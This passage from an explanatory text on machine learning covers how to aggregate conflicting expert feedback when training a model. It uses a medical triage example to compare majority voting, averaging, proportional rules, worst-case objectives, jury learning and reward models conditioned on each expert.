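In many projects, the practitioner will choose the aggregation rule by default because she writes the code. She has a weak claim to decide alone, since she may know little about medicine and patients bear the consequences.

The experts know how likely each harm is and what it is like. But weighing a night in a waiting room against a small chance of a clot isn't a purely medical question, and each expert has a reason to prefer a rule that favours their own standard. The organisation that releases the model is accountable for its advice, but may prefer too much caution if patients sue over missed clots and not over unnecessary waits. Patients suffer both kinds of harm, but may need help to understand the risks.

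It seems reasonable for the experts to estimate the risks and for representatives of the organisation and its patients to decide how bad each mistake is. The practitioner can then calculate what each candidate rule would do and show everyone the results before the release. Lee and colleagues did something similar for food donations when they asked participants how many votes each group should have.

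The people who set the costs may disagree too, and they will then need their own rule for combining their views. Suppose three of them favour risk thresholds of 10%, 10% and 3%. The median threshold is 10% and the average is 7.7%, but averaging the cost ratios behind the thresholds gives a threshold of about 5.6%. A patient with a 7% risk would go to the emergency department only under the last method. No neutral starting point avoids this problem, but the group can agree on a method before its members know which threshold it will produce.

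A written record lets other people check these choices. *FeedbackLogs* already provides a format for documenting feedback and updates, to which the practitioner could add entries about the aggregation rule. For the 1,000 messages, they might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The question and the permitted answers | Should this patient go to the emergency department now, or can she wait? |
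| How many labels the tie-breaking rule decided | 250 of 1,000 |
| The rule and the reason for it | The more urgent answer, because a missed emergency is worse than a needless visit |
| Who chose it, and when | The medical director and two patient representatives, before anyone had seen the disputed messages |
| Who objected, and why | The family doctor, who expects longer waits in the emergency department |
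| What other rules would have done | 400 emergency labels under this rule, 200 if the senior doctor decides, 150 if the current answers stay |
| When to review it | After three months, using follow-up data on patients with similar messages |

The entry on other rules is probably the most useful, because it shows readers who don't know voting theory how much the choice of rule mattered. The practitioner can produce it in a few minutes if she has kept each expert's original labels.

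## Which experts lose influence, and what can restore it

An expert can end up with almost no influence on the updated model, even when nobody intends it and the overall accuracy looks good. The record of the update shows how much the choice of rule mattered, but not whose advice the new model reflects. The practitioner can find that out by comparing the model's answers with each expert's original labels.

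### Measuring each expert's influence

Suppose five clinicians review 1,000 messages and agree on 900. On the other 100, the same three always give one answer and the same two always give the other. If the practitioner labels each message by majority vote, the two clinicians are outvoted on all 100. They still agree with 90% of the labels overall, so a practitioner who looks only at overall agreement will think the labels represent their views well.

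A proportional rule would give the two clinicians about 40 of the contested cases, because they make up 40% of the panel. The table compares the two rules:

| | Majority vote on each case | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contested cases that follow the three | 100 | 60 |
| Contested cases that follow the two | 0 | 40 |
| Labels that the worst-served clinician rejects | 100 | 60 |
| Rejected labels, summed over all five clinicians | 200 | 240 |
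| Labels that change if one of the three leaves | 100 become ties | At least 10 |
| Labels that change if one of the two leaves | 0 | At least 15 |

The proportional rule helps the worst-served clinicians but increases the total number of rejected labels.

When experts give scores or comparisons, the practitioner can use the model's loss on each expert's feedback instead of counting labels. She should subtract the loss of a model trained on that expert's feedback alone, because some experts' feedback is harder for any model to fit.

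A practitioner can measure an expert's influence by retraining the model without that expert's feedback and counting the answers that change. Some answers change between runs anyway, so she also needs a comparison run with everyone's feedback and a different random seed. The measure can mislead when the same four clinicians on a panel of five always outvote the fifth. Removing any one clinician then changes nothing, although the four decide every contested case. Removing whole groups, such as everyone from one speciality, reveals this kind of influence.

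Low influence is sometimes fair. The clinician who overlooked the flight should not win 20% of the disputes about calf pain. Low influence is under-representation only if it falls short of the expert's share of the panel or another stated standard of fairness.

### What majority labels lose

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels matched each annotator's own labels in eight yes-or-no tasks on emotion, sentiment and hate speech. On the disgust task, Cohen's kappa between the annotator and the majority was below 0.3 for 27 of 82 annotators. On the sentiment task, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. The majority labels for joy matched most annotators' labels about equally well.

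In the sentiment data, the average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. The differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. Kappa varied much more within each racial group, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27, than between the two groups. The researchers excluded groups with fewer than 50 annotators, so the analysis doesn't cover the smallest groups.

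Some of the low agreement may come from careless labelling, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. The sentiment annotators' individual kappas are also imprecise, because each annotator labelled only 40 texts on average. On the other hand, each text had only about four labels, and an annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label, which would make agreement look higher than it would with an independent majority.

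These annotators were judging everyday language, not acting as domain experts. None of the 13 radiologists mentioned earlier matched the group's majority on more than 89% of images, which suggests that majority voting can discard specialists' judgments too. That figure doesn't show whether the discarded judgments were errors or defensible dissent.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports a later example from safety labelling. The researchers learned rules that predict what each demographic group considers unsafe and compared them with rules learned from majority labels. They found that models trained on the majority labels would not learn that certain groups consider some samples harmful. The least affected groups were mostly the largest in their categories, including women and white annotators.

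One suggested fix is to add the missing groups' rules to the majority model. This is easy because their rules can only make a model more likely to call something unsafe. For the same reason, adding rules can't help an expert who thinks the model already sends too many patients to hospital.

### When averaging favours the majority

Averaging experts' preferences, like voting, can leave a minority with less than its share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal for deciding what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a list of weights for the features of an outcome, such as how many people are hurt, and averages the lists.

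We can picture each person's list of weights as an arrow. Two people rank every pair of outcomes in the same order if their arrows point the same way, and in reverse order if their arrows point in opposite directions. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of pairs on which two people disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°.

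Suppose three clinicians share one arrow, two share another, and all the arrows have the same length. The average lies between them, and its distance from the majority's arrow determines how many disputes the two clinicians win:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree on | Disputed pairs that the two clinicians win |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% |
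| 170° | 94% | 11.0% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The two clinicians have close to their 40% share of the influence when they nearly agree with their colleagues, and almost none when they disagree most. When the two groups are exactly opposed, the minority's weights only shorten the majority's vector, which doesn't change any ranking.

Feffer and colleagues' results are mathematical and assume two groups, with full agreement within each group. They don't measure how often real panels divide this way. But the problem would also affect a practitioner who averages the parameters of simple scoring models trained on different experts' feedback.

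### Small specialities, busy experts and missing answers

The makeup of a panel can reduce an expert's influence before the practitioner applies any rule for combining feedback. If a panel has four family doctors and one psychiatrist, the family doctors can outvote the psychiatrist even on messages about psychosis. The practitioner also can't tell whether a lone psychiatrist's view is common in the field. Asking two or three outside psychiatrists to review the disputed messages would help with both problems without giving one person a permanent veto.

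Limited time can also reduce an expert's influence. If a surgeon can label only 100 of 1,000 messages, and the other experts disagree on 100 of the 1,000, a random selection will include about ten of the contested messages. The practitioner could have the other experts label everything first, then send the surgeon mostly contested messages. The selection should still include some that the others agreed on, because the surgeon may notice a problem they all missed.

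An expert can also lose influence because none of the available answers expresses her view. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* describes this problem in San Francisco's schools, where families ranked the schools they wanted and an algorithm assigned places. Some parents wanted better programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they couldn't request by ranking existing schools. Even giving every child their first choice would have left the schools heavily segregated. Ranking also took time, because families had 72 elementary schools to consider and many parents attended several tours. In 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

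The comparison with expert panels is only an analogy. But if a clinician has to choose between two bad replies and the model learns to give the less harmful one, she will appear well served on all the measures above. A "none of these" option with room for a comment would reveal the problem, and the practitioner can report how often each expert uses it.

### Exaggerated feedback

Experts who know how the practitioner will combine their feedback may have a reason to misreport their views. Suppose three experts rate the urgency of a message from 0 to 10. Their honest ratings are 6, 6 and 3, so the mean is 5. If the third expert reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to her real view. If the practitioner uses the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0.

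If the other two both respond by reporting 9, the mean rises to 6, and the third expert can't lower her rating any further. Her exaggeration has then gained her nothing, and none of the ratings is honest.

Feffer and colleagues found a similar result for averaged preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average exactly where the majority wants it. Suppose the three clinicians' true arrows point 90° away from those of the other two experts. If the other two report honestly, the clinicians can report an arrow turned about 42° further away from them, and the average will point in the clinicians' true direction.

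Sometimes the two sides reach a stable point, where neither can gain by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority then wins every disputed pair. With a three-to-two split, a stable point exists only when the true arrows are less than about 138° apart. At wider angles, one side can always gain by changing its report.

Using the median of each weight prevents a single expert from gaining by exaggerating. But in Feffer and colleagues' two-group setting, it also lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

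A *random dictatorship* picks one expert at random and uses only that person's feedback. No expert gains by lying, and each group's chance of deciding matches its share of the panel. But if one draw covers the whole release, there is a 40% chance that one of the two clinicians decides every contested case and a 60% chance that neither decides any.

Reliability weights based on agreement create the opposite incentive, because an expert who wants to keep her weight has a reason to report what she expects her colleagues to say. Experts have less room for either kind of misreporting when the practitioner can later check their estimates against outcomes. Feffer and colleagues also argue that people with conflicting values need ways to discuss them, because no voting method alone will reconcile those values.

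### Sharing out the contested cases

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies voting rules that take earlier decisions into account. The paper points out that if a fixed group with 51% of the votes always agrees, choosing the most popular option each time lets that group make every decision.

One of the rules they recommend, *Sequential Phragmén*, can be described as sharing a cost. Each time an answer wins, its supporters split a cost of 1 between them, and the rule adds each person's part to a running total. For the panel of five, the next answer to win is the one that would leave its supporters with the lower total:

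| Contested case | Total for each of the three if they win | Total for each of the two if they win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | The three |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | The two |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | The three |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie, broken for the two |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | The three |

Everyone's total is now 1, so the pattern repeats, and the two clinicians win 40 of every 100 contested cases. The practitioner doesn't need to identify the groups in advance. Chandak and colleagues prove that the rule also protects people who agree only some of the time. If two of five experts agree on half of the cases, at least one of them should support the decision in at least 20% of all cases, rounded down to a whole number of cases.

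One test of proportional rules used the Moral Machine dataset, a large public survey about accidents involving self-driving cars. A preference model was trained for each country, and the models then voted under these rules. When the countries' preferences differed, the results were much fairer across countries than those of a single model trained on everyone's answers. The respondents were members of the public, not specialists.

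Experts can also manipulate this rule by hiding their agreement. Suppose five clinicians agree on the first message but split three to two in the next dispute. If all five report honestly, they share the loss of influence from the first decision, and the three win the next dispute. If the two pretend to disagree on the first message, the three win it and bear the whole loss, so the two win the next dispute.

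The main objection to taking turns is that it can produce arbitrary advice. Of 100 patients who describe the same calf pain, 40 would get different advice from the other 60 because of the order in which their messages arrived. Training on these labels can also remove the minority's influence, as it can with coin flips. If the model can't tell the messages apart and always gives the more probable answer, every patient gets the majority's advice.

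Proportionality can also produce incoherent plans when decisions depend on one another. Suppose three clinicians want drug A with its monitoring test, and two want drug B with a different test. If the rule gives the three their choice of drug and the two their choice of test, the patient gets drug A with the test meant for drug B, which nobody recommended. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that real issues can't always be decided separately. When they can't, the panel should vote on complete plans.

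Proportionality makes least sense when disagreement comes from error. Suppose each clinician independently gives the right answer 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. When the panel splits three to two, the majority is right 70% of the time. Following the minority in 40% of these cases would lower accuracy to 54%.

When experts apply different standards, the practitioner can sometimes share influence among them and still give the same advice to patients with the same risk. Suppose three of five clinicians send patients to the emergency department when the risk is above 10%, and the other two do so when it is above 3%. They disagree about patients with risks between these levels. If those risks are evenly spread, a single threshold of 7.2% would mean sending the 40% of contested patients with the highest risks, which matches the share of clinicians who use the lower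 threshold.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, apply the same idea to scoring models. They replace the average of the arrows with the *angular mean*, which is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the experts' arrows. With the three clinicians and the two separated by an angle $\theta$, it lies at the angle $a$ from the majority's arrow that minimises

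$$0.6a^2 + 0.4(\theta - a)^2$$

The solution is $a = 0.4\theta$, so the two clinicians win 40% of disputed pairs at every angle in the earlier table. There is no simple formula for the angular mean when there are more groups, but a computer can usually find it. The model still treats cases consistently because its weights are fixed.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, each group agrees on average with a fraction of the pairwise rankings at least as large as its share of the panel. The proof assumes that differences between items are equally likely to point in any direction. The guarantee is also weak for an individual, since one expert in a panel of five is guaranteed to agree with only 20% of the rankings, while coin flips would match her 50% of the time.

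This weakness appeared in tests on a dataset of 404 people's preferences about kidney exchange. The worst-served person got 135 times the proportional entitlement but still agreed with only about a third of the rankings. People's preferences were similar enough that the ordinary average did almost as well as the angular mean.

The researchers then kept only the two features that made people's preferences differ most. The worst-served person now got 0.3 times the entitlement under the ordinary average and 3.3 times under the angular mean, which still agreed with that person on less than 1% of the rankings. A more flexible rule, which adjusts to each group of items it ranks, reached 76 times the entitlement, or about 19% of the rankings.

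These results suggest that practitioners can keep the ordinary average when their experts mostly agree. When the experts are sharply divided, practitioners should check both how many disputes each expert wins and whether the combination rule meets a formal standard of proportionality.

### Protecting the worst-served expert

A worst-case objective chooses the model that does best for whoever benefits least. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their method first divides annotators into groups by the comparisons they make. It fits a reward model to each group, reassigns annotators to the model that best explains their choices, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot $\pi$ to achieve

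$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} F_u(\pi)$$

where $F_u$ is the average reward that group $u$ would give the chatbot's outputs, minus the usual penalty for moving too far from the current model.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a single reward model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences. The minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. In a test with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity. A language model trained with one reward model wrote text that was very positive but not brief. The researchers report that their method served the minority better in tests on two language models, but none of these tests used a panel of domain experts.

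The method gives small groups a lot of influence. Suppose a model must choose a probability $p$ for sending the calf patient to the emergency department. One clinician's loss is $-\log p$, and each of four colleagues has a loss of $-\log(1-p)$. The largest of these losses is minimized when $p$ is 50%, and this would still be true if 99 colleagues disagreed with her. A soft label, by contrast, would give her answer a probability of 20% on a panel of five and 1% on a panel of 100.

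This influence becomes a veto when one expert is mistaken. Suppose the clinician who overlooked the flight and four colleagues rate two candidate models from 0 to 10:

| | Each of the four colleagues | Mistaken clinician | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Model Y | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 |

The worst-case objective chooses model Y, which scores five points lower than X for each of the four colleagues and one point higher for the clinician who made the mistake. That clinician could force the same choice by exaggerating his dissatisfaction with X.

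The practitioner could instead minimise the largest shortfall, where an expert's shortfall is the gap between their score for the chosen model and their score for their best possible model. This prevents a harsh rater from dominating simply by scoring everything low, but the mistaken clinician can still veto a model. Suppose each colleague would give their best possible model a 9 and the clinician would give his a 10. The largest shortfall is then 8 for model X and 7 for model Y, so this method still chooses Y. Feffer and colleagues warn that methods based on the largest shortfall may also let experts gain by misreporting their scores.

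A safer approach is to correct factual errors first and then set a minimum score for every expert whose standard is defensible. The practitioner can then choose the model with the highest average among those that meet the minimum for all of these experts. She and the panel still have to agree on the minimum, and if the standards conflict too strongly, there may be no model that meets it.

### Choosing a jury

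In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model on everyone's judgments, then let the practitioner choose whose judgments count. The jury could be six emergency physicians and six family doctors, for example. The model predicts how each juror would judge a new case and combines the predictions. If the practitioner specifies groups instead of named people, the method draws many juries with the same composition and uses the median of their verdicts. It can also report how often those juries disagree.

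The model predicts an annotator's judgment by combining a language model's representation of the text with information about the annotator and the groups they belong to. This lets it learn from people with similar views when one person has labelled only a few cases. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each with five toxicity ratings from a pool of 17,280 annotators.

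The model's predictions of individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 were off by an average of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The model also predicted the average ratings of ten-person juries with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

The researchers then asked online community moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of their designs. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset. Using these juries instead of the standard model changed an average of 13.6% of decisions on whether a comment was toxic. Annotators disagreed more about the comments whose classification changed. The study does not show that the new decisions were better for the communities.

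A practitioner can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. Suppose an average emergency physician has a 90% chance of recommending the emergency department for a message, and an average family doctor has a 20% chance. A jury of four emergency physicians and eight family doctors averages 43%. Replacing one family doctor with an emergency physician raises the average to 49%, and replacing a second raises it to 55%, which reverses the decision if the threshold is 50%.

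The main objection is that the practitioner can exclude a relevant expert or choose a jury that agrees with her. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting affected people challenge it. Representation also doesn't guarantee influence, because a group with five of twelve seats can lose every vote, as the two clinicians did at the start. The practitioner therefore has to choose the voting rule as well as the seats.

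Small specialities remain a problem because Gordon and colleagues' system doesn't allow a group on the jury if the dataset has too few of its members to draw from. In their study, they had to remove an average of 4% of the requested juror profiles because too few people had those combinations of characteristics. A panel of five clinicians would have no larger pool to draw from, so the practitioner could only choose how much weight to give each of them. Gordon and colleagues propose medical decisions as a future use but tested the method only on toxic comments.

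### Models conditioned on an expert or orientation

The practitioner can also keep the experts' views separate inside one model by making the expert's identity an input. If she enters the same patient message with a different expert's identifier, the model predicts that expert's answer. Jury learning uses such a model as its first step. The practitioner can also use the model to show the panel where its members would disagree on new cases.

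A model could identify experts by orientation instead of by name. A mental health model, for example, might have a setting for each of the three approaches that Jafari and colleagues found among their psychiatrists, such as putting safety first. This would help when many experts share an approach but each has labelled only a few cases. The risk is that it treats experts who share an orientation as interchangeable. Gordon and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.81 when it was given only an annotator's demographic groups, and 0.61 when it was also given the annotator's identity. Most of its improvement over the standard model therefore came from information about the individual. However, clinical orientation might predict judgments better than demographic groups do.

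*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward models so that the share preferring one reply matches the share of annotators who prefer it, without needing the annotators' names or groups. If three of five clinicians prefer a reply, about 60% of the reward models should prefer it too. With only a few annotators for each comparison, the observed share is an imprecise estimate of wider opinion, so some error remains even if the models match that opinion perfectly. Like a soft label, the method preserves how many people disagree but doesn't show which experts disagree.

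The main objection is that someone still has to choose one reply, as with separate outputs for each annotator. A clinic could choose the orientation that fits its policy, but it would then control the standard, and patients might not know that another orientation would give different advice.

An expert's predicted vote may also be wrong, especially if the expert labelled few cases. The model fills the gaps with other people's judgments, so a busy specialist's predicted views can drift towards the majority's. Before each release, the practitioner can ask every expert to judge some new contested messages and compare their answers with the model's predictions. If the errors are much larger for one expert, the practitioner should use that expert's real judgments on disputed cases until more feedback has been collected.
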